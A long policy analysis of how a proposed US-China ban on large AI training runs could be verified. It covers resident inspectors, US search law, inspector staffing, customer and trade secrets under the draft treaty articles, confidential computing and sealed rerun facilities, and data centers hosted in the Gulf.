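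Nuclear inspections raise the question of how the maps and registers they produce might later be used. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its operating enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States struck both sites in June 2025. If Anyone Builds It treats this vulnerability as an advantage of concentrating equipment in a few places, because other states can more easily destroy it if the owner cheats. A government asked to show foreign inspectors around its largest data centers might see the same vulnerability as a reason to refuse.

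### Inspectors who stay

Permanent inspectors are normal in some American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues note. The plant gives them an office and lets them move around much as its employees do. They can learn how the plant normally runs and notice anything unusual. A resident inspector at a data center could do the same, for instance by learning which software updates disturb the sensors.

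The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at US nuclear plants aren't on site around the clock. They work for the US government and are mainly concerned with safety, which the plant's owner wants too. A Chinese inspector at a Virginia data center would be looking for violations on behalf of a rival state, so the provider would probably want the inspector escorted at all times.

Slaughterhouse inspection is closer to Article IV's approval rule. American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless government inspection staff are there, so an absent inspector stops production. An absent inspector would also stop a training run under the draft agreement, but the company would need two inspectors, one of them foreign.

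The closest precedent for foreign inspectors is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. For 13 years, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a former missile production site in Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, made rocket motors. Up to 30 inspectors at a time could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't go inside the plant.

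Inspectors could monitor missiles from the gate because missiles have to leave on a vehicle. A trained model can leave over a cable or be used on site. Scher and colleagues think instruments around a data center could provide some evidence, but they expect adequate verification to require some access inside. Magna therefore shows that an American company can operate for years with inspectors from a rival power at its gate, but under easier conditions than Article VII would impose.

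### Entry under American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs how foreign inspectors can enter private property in the United States. The government first asks the company for consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It has to show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons selected it properly, but it doesn't need evidence of a crime.

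A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, which means showing probable cause and specifying what the inspectors will search. The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

The warrants are included because the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches extends to businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although a neutral inspection plan can be enough to get one. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels to the only four it had recognised (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards), a list that also leaves out data centers.

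For continuous verification, Congress would probably do better to require a licence to operate a covered chip cluster, as it does for nuclear power plants, and make admitting inspectors a condition of the licence. A company might still challenge that condition in court, and it is hard to predict whether judges would accept it for an industry with so little history of inspection. In shared buildings, the law would have to bind the tenants too, because a landlord generally can't consent to a search of space that a tenant controls.

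Challenge inspections would be legally harder. The US government would have only 24 hours to persuade a judge, and the evidence might come from a Chinese intelligence agency that refuses to identify its source. Even if the government had voted for the inspection, a judge could find the evidence insufficient, and the United States would then be unable to meet its obligation in time. A licence could include the company's consent to searches of its other buildings, but that wouldn't cover a warehouse whose owner had never applied for a licence.

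### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on how many sites states declare, which nobody knows yet. About 32 million H100-equivalents are outside the 60 or so largest data centers on Epoch AI's list. There would be about 700 sites in total if the other sites averaged 50,000 H100-equivalents each, and about 3,300 if they averaged 10,000.

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works around 1,800 of them. The table assumes that the United States and China each staff every site.

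| Declared sites | One inspector per state on duty | Two per state on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 700 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 3,300 | 33,000 | 66,000 |

The smallest figure is more than twice the IAEA's roughly 275 field inspectors, and 7,000 is about 25 times as many. The totals don't include managers, laboratory staff or the staff providers would need to escort inspectors.

Inspectors would cost little by the industry's standards. Ten inspectors per site, at $200,000 each, would cost $2 million a year. Hut 8's first lease at Beacon Point averages about $650 million a year for half the campus, so the inspectors would add about 0.3 percent to that tenant's rent. At a site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents, the same team would cost $2,000 per chip each year, which is a strong reason to move small clusters together.

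Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Guards and ordinary technicians could do much of the daily work, but checking training code against a whitelist requires specialists. The ban would put some AI researchers out of work, and the two governments could hire them.

Inspectors also don't need to be at every site around the clock. If they were present day and night at the 60 largest sites but worked only weekday shifts at the other 640, the two countries would need about 2,100 people, with cameras and meters covering the remaining hours. That is still almost eight times the number of IAEA field inspectors, but it seems achievable for two large governments. The smaller sites would have to use fewer connected chips or slower links, so that an alarm on Friday night could wait until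 an inspector arrived.

### A Chinese inspector in Virginia

Suppose a provider has three buildings on a campus in Virginia. The first contains only AI chips. The second has AI racks alongside ordinary servers for banks and hospitals. The third is part of a government cloud region, a group of data centers reserved for public agencies and their contractors. Microsoft has such a region in Virginia, and Amazon says only American citizens working in the United States operate its equivalent.

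Inspecting the first building would be fairly easy. A Chinese inspector could work there with an escort, check serial numbers and watch technicians replace failed chips. The two governments would need to agree on the sensors, because the Americans wouldn't want an unexamined Chinese device next to the servers and the Chinese wouldn't trust an American one. They could build several identical sensors together and let the Chinese choose which one to install. Each side could then take apart one of the remaining sensors to check for hidden functions.

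In the second building, the AI racks would sit in a separately metered cage. The inspector would take a fixed route to the cage and occasionally pick some ordinary racks at random for staff to open, to show that they contained no AI chips. The inspector wouldn't need to see the bank records or patient files on those servers. However, the banks and hospitals may also use the AI racks, and inspecting those jobs could reveal customers' secrets that need protection.

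The arrangement would probably fail at the third building. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, with American "digital escorts" entering their commands. Microsoft ended the practice within days. Those engineers had worked remotely for an American company, so Washington seems very unlikely to let a Chinese government official inside the buildings that house such systems. The rules for classified cloud regions, which providers keep off the public internet, are even stricter.

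From outside, the inspector could meter the third building's electricity use and examine its cables for a fast link to the other two. If the building held no AI chips, low power use and a check of a few randomly chosen racks might be convincing enough, provided the agencies agreed to have those racks opened. But government agencies use AI too. If the building held 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could reach the Strict Threshold in about 28 hours, and a power meter alone couldn't rule that out.

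### Lighter access and where it could be abused

Article VII of the draft agreement allows different verification methods for different sites, depending on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites may have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and hope that less intrusive monitoring will make the agreement acceptable to them. They still think someone must verify that these sites aren't doing dangerous AI work, and admit that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if states consider it unfair.

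One objection to lighter access is that a government that wanted to cheat would do it at the site with the fewest inspectors. Article VII sets no limit on how many sites can get lighter access or how many chips they may contain. If the United States shielded a government cloud region in Virginia, China could ask for the same treatment for data centers that serve its ministries and army. Each exemption would be understandable on its own, but together they could cover enough computing for many forbidden training runs.

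Nuclear safeguards contain a similar exemption. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept IAEA safeguards under voluntary offers (Energy Jobline, 2025), and the American offer excludes activities of direct national security significance. The same exemption would damage the training ban much more than it damages the nuclear treaty, because the treaty allows those five states to have nuclear weapons while the ban doesn't allow anyone to exceed the Strict Threshold.

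A better rule would be to allow fewer chips, or slower connections between them, wherever inspectors get less access. A sensitive site with only 100 H100-equivalents would need months to reach the Strict Threshold. A larger site could divide its chips into small groups with only slow links between them. Inspectors could examine and seal the wiring before the agency loaded any secret data, then monitor the building from outside. They could do the same in existing halls when the operator replaced the chips, which normally happens every few years. Until then, the agencies would have to empty one hall at a time or switch off its AI chips.

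Military planners may reject such limits, especially if they use large AI models in their work. The two governments would then have to decide whether to tolerate some unverified computing on each side. A small, known amount might be acceptable, but an open-ended exemption wouldn't be, because neither government could tell how close the other was to training a forbidden model.

The fourth premise is that outsiders can check the machines on site. This is reasonable for large commercial data centers, though it would require new American law and at least a couple of thousand inspectors. It is much weaker for government regions, and for undeclared buildings in the United States and China, because Article X lets either country veto an inspection of itself. Adopting the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule would do more to fix that weakness than hiring more inspectors.

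## Customer secrets and trade secrets

Inspectors who can check what the chips are doing may also see whose work it is and what it contains. A hospital, a bank and an AI company can all rent chips in the same hall, and the provider has secrets of its own. The table separates four kinds of confidential information.

| Kind of information | What inspectors need | What they could learn by accident |
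|---|---|---|
| The customer's data | Nothing, for a report on job type and quantity; above the Monitored Threshold, the training data | Medical records, bank details, classified files |
| The customer's model and code | A digital fingerprint of the model; above the Monitored Threshold, the training code | How to copy or run the model |
| The provider's designs and usage figures | Chip counts, connections, power use, chip-hours | Idle capacity, details of its own chips, which customers are growing |
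| Personal data protected by law | The names of the people who control a customer | Anything personal in the customer's files |

A customer's data often includes personal data, which the customer has less say over. A drug company can agree to show inspectors its own research, but it generally can't agree on behalf of the patients in its records.

A competitor who saw a provider's list of chip-hours by customer could tell which AI companies were expanding. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, because the authorities can't enforce a limit on computation without counting it.

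### The conflict between Articles IV and X

Article IV of the draft agreement requires a report before any training run above the Monitored Threshold, and the report must include all the training code and data. CTB staff get supervised access, with safeguards against copying and a log of who looked at what. They can refuse the run if the access is inadequate. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the safeguards should protect information such as health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified data.

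The CTB can also require the state to hand over checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, including the finished version. Inspectors may not carry data out of the building themselves.

Article X requires the CTB to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It also requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including reports, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding any of it. The CTB can do both only if it protects secrets from everyone except those two governments. Scher and colleagues may well intend this, since they expect each government to insist on its own analysis, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

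How much would reach Washington and Beijing depends partly on how one reads Article IV. If the training data is part of the report, the CTB has to pass it on. If CTB staff only look at the data on site, one could argue that the CTB never receives it and has to share only their notes. That argument wouldn't apply to a checkpoint, because the CTB would have a copy.

The checkpoint rule exposes the most when a company fine-tunes an existing model. Suppose an AI company uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP to further train its best model, which it built before the ban. The computing would cost less than $20,000 at October 2026 prices, but the checkpoint would contain the whole model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The CTB could request the checkpoint and would then have to give it to the Chinese government. A Chinese company would face the same problem in reverse.

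Other states would get a worse deal, because their companies' secrets could go to two foreign governments and they would not automatically get anything in return. The Executive Council may also share sensitive information with other states it invites to its discussions.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents that are more protective. Intelligence agencies commonly follow a "third party rule", which bars them from passing on what a partner has told them without the partner's permission. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. The version of *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website contains the same promise to protect secrets but no clause on unfiltered sharing.

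The draft agreement could drop that clause for customers' content without losing much. American and Chinese inspectors must already approve each monitored run on site, so both governments can check the code and data without owning copies. The CTB could send the governments the model's fingerprint, the amount of computation and the result of the review. It could also test the model at the data center, which would remove most of the need for checkpoints.

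On-site review protects data better than it protects code, because an expert could remember a clever training method that fits on one page but not terabytes of patient records. The whitelist of permitted techniques limits this risk somewhat. Runs above the Monitored Threshold can use only techniques on the list, and a method that only one company knows is unlikely to be on it.

### What a provider could promise

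A German drug company might rent American chips to train a model on its laboratory results, using 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the draft agreement, its cloud provider could promise that every look at the data would be logged and that inspectors wouldn't take the data away, but it couldn't promise to keep the finished model from the American and Chinese governments.

A hospital that only runs a finished model could expect much more privacy, but not complete privacy, because inspectors who repeat one of its jobs to check a declaration need the inputs. At a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors who repeated 25 random chip-hours a day would probably catch a run at the Strict Threshold. If the hospital used 1,000 chip-hours a day there, they would have about a 1 percent chance of picking at least one of them on any given day and a 98 percent chance over a year. On average, they would see the inputs to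 about four of the hospital's 365,000 chip-hours that year. To catch runs as small as 10^22 FLOP, they would have to see the inputs to about one of its chip-hours every day. An hour of a medical chatbot's work could include conversations with many patients.

The provider's own staff might also disclose information. Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, and any part of a contract that would silence them is void. An engineer could therefore reveal part of a customer's work to show that it was an illegal training run. The exception is sensible, but the provider's contract would have to mention it.

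### What providers promise now

Cloud companies promise customers a good deal of privacy. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article on whether monitoring compute is constitutional in the United States, compares the public commitments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon says it doesn't access or use customers' content without their consent except "to comply with law". Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

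The companies also use technical barriers. All three offer encryption, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys to themselves. Amazon says its staff can maintain its confidential computing system only through a small set of commands that cannot access customer data, and that no operator can bypass this restriction.

A treaty would override the contracts much more easily than the technical barriers. Amazon's terms already make an exception for legal demands, and Microsoft answers requests made through a valid legal process. A new law could therefore require providers to disclose anything they can read, but not to hand over a key they have never had. For data encrypted with such a key, either the provider would have to redesign its systems or customers would have to cooperate.

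Industry has also objected to giving the government information about customers, and its objections to customer identification began well before the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Lu cites October 2021 letters from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and from a technology think tank to support the point that foreign hackers could evade the checks with stolen documents, shell companies or accounts bought from verified customers. In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, through which industry executives advise the president, criticised the plan on similar grounds and also raised concerns about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

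These objections are reasonable against collecting every foreign customer's details, especially if the checks are easy to evade, but much weaker against reporting chip-hours, which providers already count for billing.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft showed that a provider can act against a customer without reading its files. On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the data was reportedly stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

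In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a new review. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

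According to Smith, the reviewers never opened the ministry's content. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The case suggests that business records can be enough to confirm a specific suspicion and cut off a customer. Finding the problem is harder. Microsoft didn't act after its May review, and it began the review that led it to act only after outside reporting. It then took 50 days to act, and according to the Guardian the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A review that takes this long would be too slow to stop a training run that takes hours.

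A training ban would be easier to check from such records, though. Chip-hours show whether a customer had enough computing to break the ban, while storage bills can't show whether a file contains an intercepted phone call. Software could also check chip-hours every hour, without waiting for a news report. The provider would still need other evidence to tell training from inference. The case also rests largely on Microsoft's own account of what its reviewers looked at, which a foreign government might not accept.

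### Searches and compelled speech

If Congress ordered providers to report on their customers, both customers and providers could sue. Lu, then a Stanford law student, argues that their chances would depend on what the reports contained.

Customers would rely on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts a private company's searches only when the company acts as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court found that Google wasn't a government agent when it scanned files for known images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. Lu thinks a court could decide differently if a law required providers to look inside customers' training jobs.

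Customers would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which has never given anyone a right to stop the police from working out what a text means. Lu sides with later writers who reply that anyone can learn a language but nobody can realistically guess a good encryption key. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital information since Kerr wrote, notably in its decisions on mobile phone searches (2014) and phone location records (2018). The courts haven't settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy for data in the cloud.

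Business records have less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because callers give those numbers to the phone company, which records them for business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat records of how much computing a customer bought the same way. Encrypted content would still be protected. A provider could try to get customers' consent through its terms of service, but courts disagree on whether accepting such terms amounts to consent.

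The providers would rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, the government can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks a report on the time and size of a training run would pass this test. A provider's opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously might fail it. The providers' strongest claim would be against an order to build a backdoor, because courts have often treated computer code as a form of speech. A court might have settled the question in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

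A report limited to job type and quantity avoids most of these problems. The quantity comes from billing records, and the provider needs no backdoor because it doesn't read customers' content. Collecting only this information also makes a training ban easier to defend than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered models that could help with cyberattacks. Under a ban based on computation, authorities mostly need the information that is easiest to collect legally, though Lu worries that such information may reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

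The law is less clear on reporting job type. The customer's bill doesn't show it, so the government would be requiring the provider to infer it from power use or other signals. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from outside. In a 2018 case from Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that collecting data from the city's smart electricity meters was a search of people's homes, though a reasonable one. A customer could argue that using a sensor to identify an encrypted job is much the same. The argument is weaker for a rented server than for a home, and the provider owns the equipment and already measures its power. A court would therefore probably allow the report, especially if the report gave the detector's result and error rate and didn't accuse the customer of a crime.

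It is harder to decide what may happen after an alarm. Appeals courts disagree on whether investigators need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. One court that didn't require a warrant relied on the accuracy of Google's image matching. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work, so a judge might well require more evidence before inspectors opened a customer's job. The provider could instead respond to an alarm by pausing the job and asking the customer to explain it.

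Lu's argument applies most strongly to Article IV, which requires access to the content itself. Congress could make this access a condition of permission for runs above the Monitored Threshold, and customers who refused could keep their data private and limit themselves to smaller runs. Customers might still challenge the condition in court, particularly if a foreign government received the data. Congress could also let providers refuse large groups of connected chips to customers whose encrypted jobs nobody can check, which would avoid forcing anyone to write a backdoor.

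### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets customers use a provider's chips without trusting the provider to respect their privacy. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for signatures made with it.
2. When a job starts, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software and closes off a protected area that the provider's own software can't read.
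3. It signs the fingerprint, which produces a statement called an attestation.
4. The customer checks the attestation and then sends the key that unlocks its data and model inside the protected area.

Confidential computing protects the customer from a dishonest employee at the provider, but it also keeps out the provider's monitoring software. The provider can't read the customer's code, and on Nvidia's H100 the protected mode turns off the counters that would help measure computation, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The provider would therefore need to rely more on billing records and external sensors.

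Attestation could also help inspectors. The customer would run an agreed monitoring program in the protected area, and the chip would attest that the program was unchanged. The program would release only the type of job, the amount of computation and the model's fingerprint. Inspectors could then trust the report without seeing the customer's data. Under a training ban, providers could require this program for any encrypted job on more than a certain number of connected chips.

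In 2026, technology that keeps customers' computing private is sold commercially, but most of the technology for monitoring it is not. Microsoft and Google rent out H100s with confidential computing, and Nvidia announced in January that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection to all 72 chips in a rack. Researchers have proposed ways to prove how much computation a training run used or which data went into it, but these methods haven't had the testing a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. They had seen no significant progress towards this by November 2025.

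Physical attacks are a serious weakness, because the provider and its government control the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They could also use those signing keys to make an unprotected job on Nvidia chips appear protected. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such attacks. Cameras and seals would make them harder to carry out unnoticed.

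The manufacturer has to be trustworthy too. China would have little reason to believe an attestation that depends on a key from Nvidia, an American company that the US government could secretly pressure. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Until both sides can examine how manufacturers create and store the keys, attestation is better at protecting customers from their provider than at reassuring a rival state.

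### Sealed rooms and yes-or-no sensors

Inspectors could rerun declared jobs in a sealed facility that both governments control. They would pick the jobs at random, and the provider would then bring in encrypted copies. Each government would hold part of the key, so neither could open the copies alone. Computers that both sides had examined would rerun the jobs and report only whether the results matched. Afterwards, the two sides would wipe the computers together or destroy the storage.

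The facility would have no network connection, and information could leave only through a narrow channel. This protects large secrets very well. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A hidden program sending the model out through 2,600 yes-or-no answers a day would need more than five million years. A short password could leak in a day, but the program would have to give false answers to send it, and a series of unexplained mismatches would attract attention.

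Sealed facilities don't need new chips, so they are easier to build soon than trustworthy attestation. The computers could be small, since a couple of H100s could repeat 25 chip-hours of computation a day. It is harder to agree on the equipment and to get AI companies to bring their most valuable models into a room that a rival government helps to guard. No two governments are publicly known to have built such a facility for AI.

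A yes-or-no sensor applies the same idea to live monitoring. Detailed power readings can reveal more than the type of job, and attackers have long used them to extract encryption keys from small devices. The sensor would therefore analyse the readings inside a sealed box and show only a green light for permitted activity or a red one for suspected training. Nuclear inspectors call this an information barrier. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on using the idea to check material from nuclear weapons. Britain and Norway later built a prototype with a red and a green light. Neither project led to routine use in an arms treaty.

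The provider has to trust that the box won't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has built it to show green whatever it detects. A red light also doesn't show what caused the alarm, which is a problem when detectors regularly produce false alarms. The box could keep an encrypted recording that can be opened only if both governments agree. If the host government refused to open it after repeated alarms, the CTB could have the chips switched off under Article VII.

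The detectors that would go inside such a box have worked in tests on small numbers of chips, but a sealed version for a whole data center would be a new device. The sealed facility therefore looks like the most practical of the three techniques for the first years of a ban. Inspectors would still need live sensors or slow connections to stop a training run in progress.

### How much exposure is acceptable

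The fifth premise is that checking can be done without exposing secrets to an unacceptable degree. This is true for most customers, because most jobs need only a report of their type and quantity, and a sealed facility could repeat a random sample of the work without showing anyone the contents. Under the draft agreement, it is false for companies that train above the Monitored Threshold, because no serious AI company would risk its best model going to a rival government over a small fine-tuning job. Limiting the unfiltered sharing in Article X to results and fingerprints, and testing models on site, would fix most of this without new technology. Some customers would still have to accept a foreign expert reading their code.

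## Data centers on foreign soil

Every company at Beacon Point in Texas is American, so one government can give orders to all of them. Hyperscale providers also run data centers in many other countries, where up to four governments can have a claim on one building.

| State | What it can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Host state, where the building stands | Admit or refuse inspectors, cut the power, seize the chips |
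| Home state, where the provider has its headquarters | Order the provider to hand over records or close accounts remotely |
| Licence state, whose export law covers the chips | Attach conditions to sales, stop new chips and spare parts |
| Customer's state | Forbid its own companies to run a job or rent from a site |

One country can fill several of these roles. For an American provider with Nvidia chips, the United States is both the home state and the licence state. If a Chinese provider runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia, China and the United States each have some control over the site despite distrusting each other, but neither can give inspectors access to it.

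### Who has to declare the site

Article V of the draft agreement makes each Party responsible for the covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction". The agreement doesn't define jurisdiction, which in international law can mean a state's authority over its territory or over its own citizens and companies abroad. If the term covers both, the United Arab Emirates and the United States would each have to declare an American company's campus in Abu Dhabi.

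However, only the host state can carry out most of the duties in Article V, such as guaranteeing that inspectors can reach the site from an airport within hours and letting them watch chips arrive and leave. Article X requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access for a challenge inspection, and Article XV requires a state that withdraws to remove the chips from its territory. The duty to declare therefore falls on the host state.

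The home state's remaining duties concern what its companies do. Under Article IV, a Party may not permit forbidden training by any entity within its jurisdiction, which would normally include an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Abu Dhabi. Article VIII also bars Parties from funding, hosting or supplying chips for prohibited research. Scher and colleagues wrote that rule for projects split between countries, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says these obligations "travel with people and organizations".

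The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar split, but only for government property. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a "Host State" as one whose territory contains facilities of another state that are subject to inspection, such as a foreign military base. A host that is a party to the convention must let the inspectors into the country immediately. A private company's data center isn't a facility of another state, so the definition wouldn't cover it.

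The draft agreement could make better use of the home state by requiring it to list every covered cluster that its companies own or operate abroad. The CTB would compare that list with the hosts' registers and immediately see any site that a host had left out. Providers already know where their chips are, so the list would take little work to compile.

### The terms for the Gulf campuses

The largest test of these rules may be in the Gulf. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October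 that the first 200 megawatts were due that year and that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned.

By the rough method used for Beacon Point, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 H100s, which could reach the Strict Threshold in about two hours.

American and Emirati officials originally discussed a plan for up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Some American officials thought the May accord lacked detailed security conditions.

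The first large approvals came with conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing those requirements. Publication would matter even more under a training ban, because China would have no reason to rely on conditions it couldn't read.

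In July 2026, the US government dropped the licence requirement for many buyers in the UAE through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer | Terms for advanced AI chips after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027; after that they must have become American companies or obtained a new approval |
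| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence still needed |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Outside the rule, so the licence and its conditions remain |

General bans on dangerous uses and users still apply to all of them. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the United States gave up much of its oversight. The limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers were conditions of the export licences, so they lapsed when the licences did. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access probably restores part of those limits, but it doesn't restore the wider security conditions. Neither rule requires anyone to report training runs.

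### An American campus with European customers

Suppose an American provider owns and runs 100,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi and rents some of them to a German carmaker. The answers to the main questions depend on whether the UAE has joined the agreement.

| Question | If the UAE is a Party | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the site? | The UAE | Arguably the United States, but it can't offer access |
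| Who admits inspectors? | The UAE | Nobody, unless the UAE agrees separately |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The CTB, unless the United States or China vetoes the order | The United States, by giving orders to the provider |

If the UAE is a Party, it files the register, and the provider's local subsidiary supplies the serial numbers. But if the carmaker wants to fine-tune a model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP, up to three governments have to report the run: the UAE because the run takes place there, the United States because an American company runs the chips, and Germany, if it is a Party, because the carmaker is German. The CTB could get three reports of the same run, or none if each government left it to the others. The agreement should make the host country responsible for reporting and give each run a single reference number.

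The carmaker would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector in Abu Dhabi. Germany and the UAE would have no say. The Chinese inspector could also be a problem for Washington. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so it and the United States would need to make an exception for inspectors.

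The UAE could carry out a shutdown by cutting the power, and the provider could do so by closing accounts from its headquarters. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A provider can evidently cut off a customer on another continent quickly, but the customer may get help from a local court. Host states' laws would therefore have to make a CTB shutdown order binding on their courts.

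The order might never be issued, because the United States could veto it to protect an American company's campus. The UAE has no veto it could use to protect G42.

### If the host stays out

Article I lets only Parties own or operate AI chips that would be dangerous without supervision, and Article VI creates a presumption against sending chips to anyone else. A data center in a non-Party state would therefore get no new chips. The agreement is much less clear about the chips already there. A Party that withdraws has 12 months to give up its covered clusters or make them inoperable, but a state that never joined has no such obligation.

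If an American company's campus abroad counts as within American jurisdiction, Article V requires the United States to keep it open to inspection, which it can't do without the host country's permission. The United States could ask the host for a separate inspection agreement and, if the host refused, order the company to switch off the chips and bring them home.

The host country might not let the provider remove its chips. When Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, foreign leasing companies had more than 400 aircraft there. Russia kept most of them, and its airlines went on flying them for years without normal access to spare parts. Seized chips would be harder to use at first, because the provider could erase its software and revoke its passwords. But competent engineers could install new software on ordinary Nvidia servers, and a large campus could then complete a forbidden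 training run in hours.

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention a possible safeguard, which is to move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Both the United States and China would have to trust the host country. The UAE would be a poor choice because it hosts American troops and has promised to cut its AI ties with China.

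Export licences offer a better way to prepare for a host that doesn't join the treaty. The United States already attaches similar conditions to nuclear technology. Its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the UAE places American nuclear exports under international safeguards and lets Washington demand their return if the UAE seriously breaches the terms. A chip licence could likewise require the host to admit treaty inspectors and to return the chips if it later expelled them. Washington could still write such terms into Saudi licences. In the UAE, it would have to start with G42, whose approval expires in April 2027, or change the July rule.

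### Data centers as military targets

War has made Gulf governments less willing to concentrate their AI chips at one well-known site. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate UAE site.

By September, Emirati officials were revising the plans for the 5-gigawatt project, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. Officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

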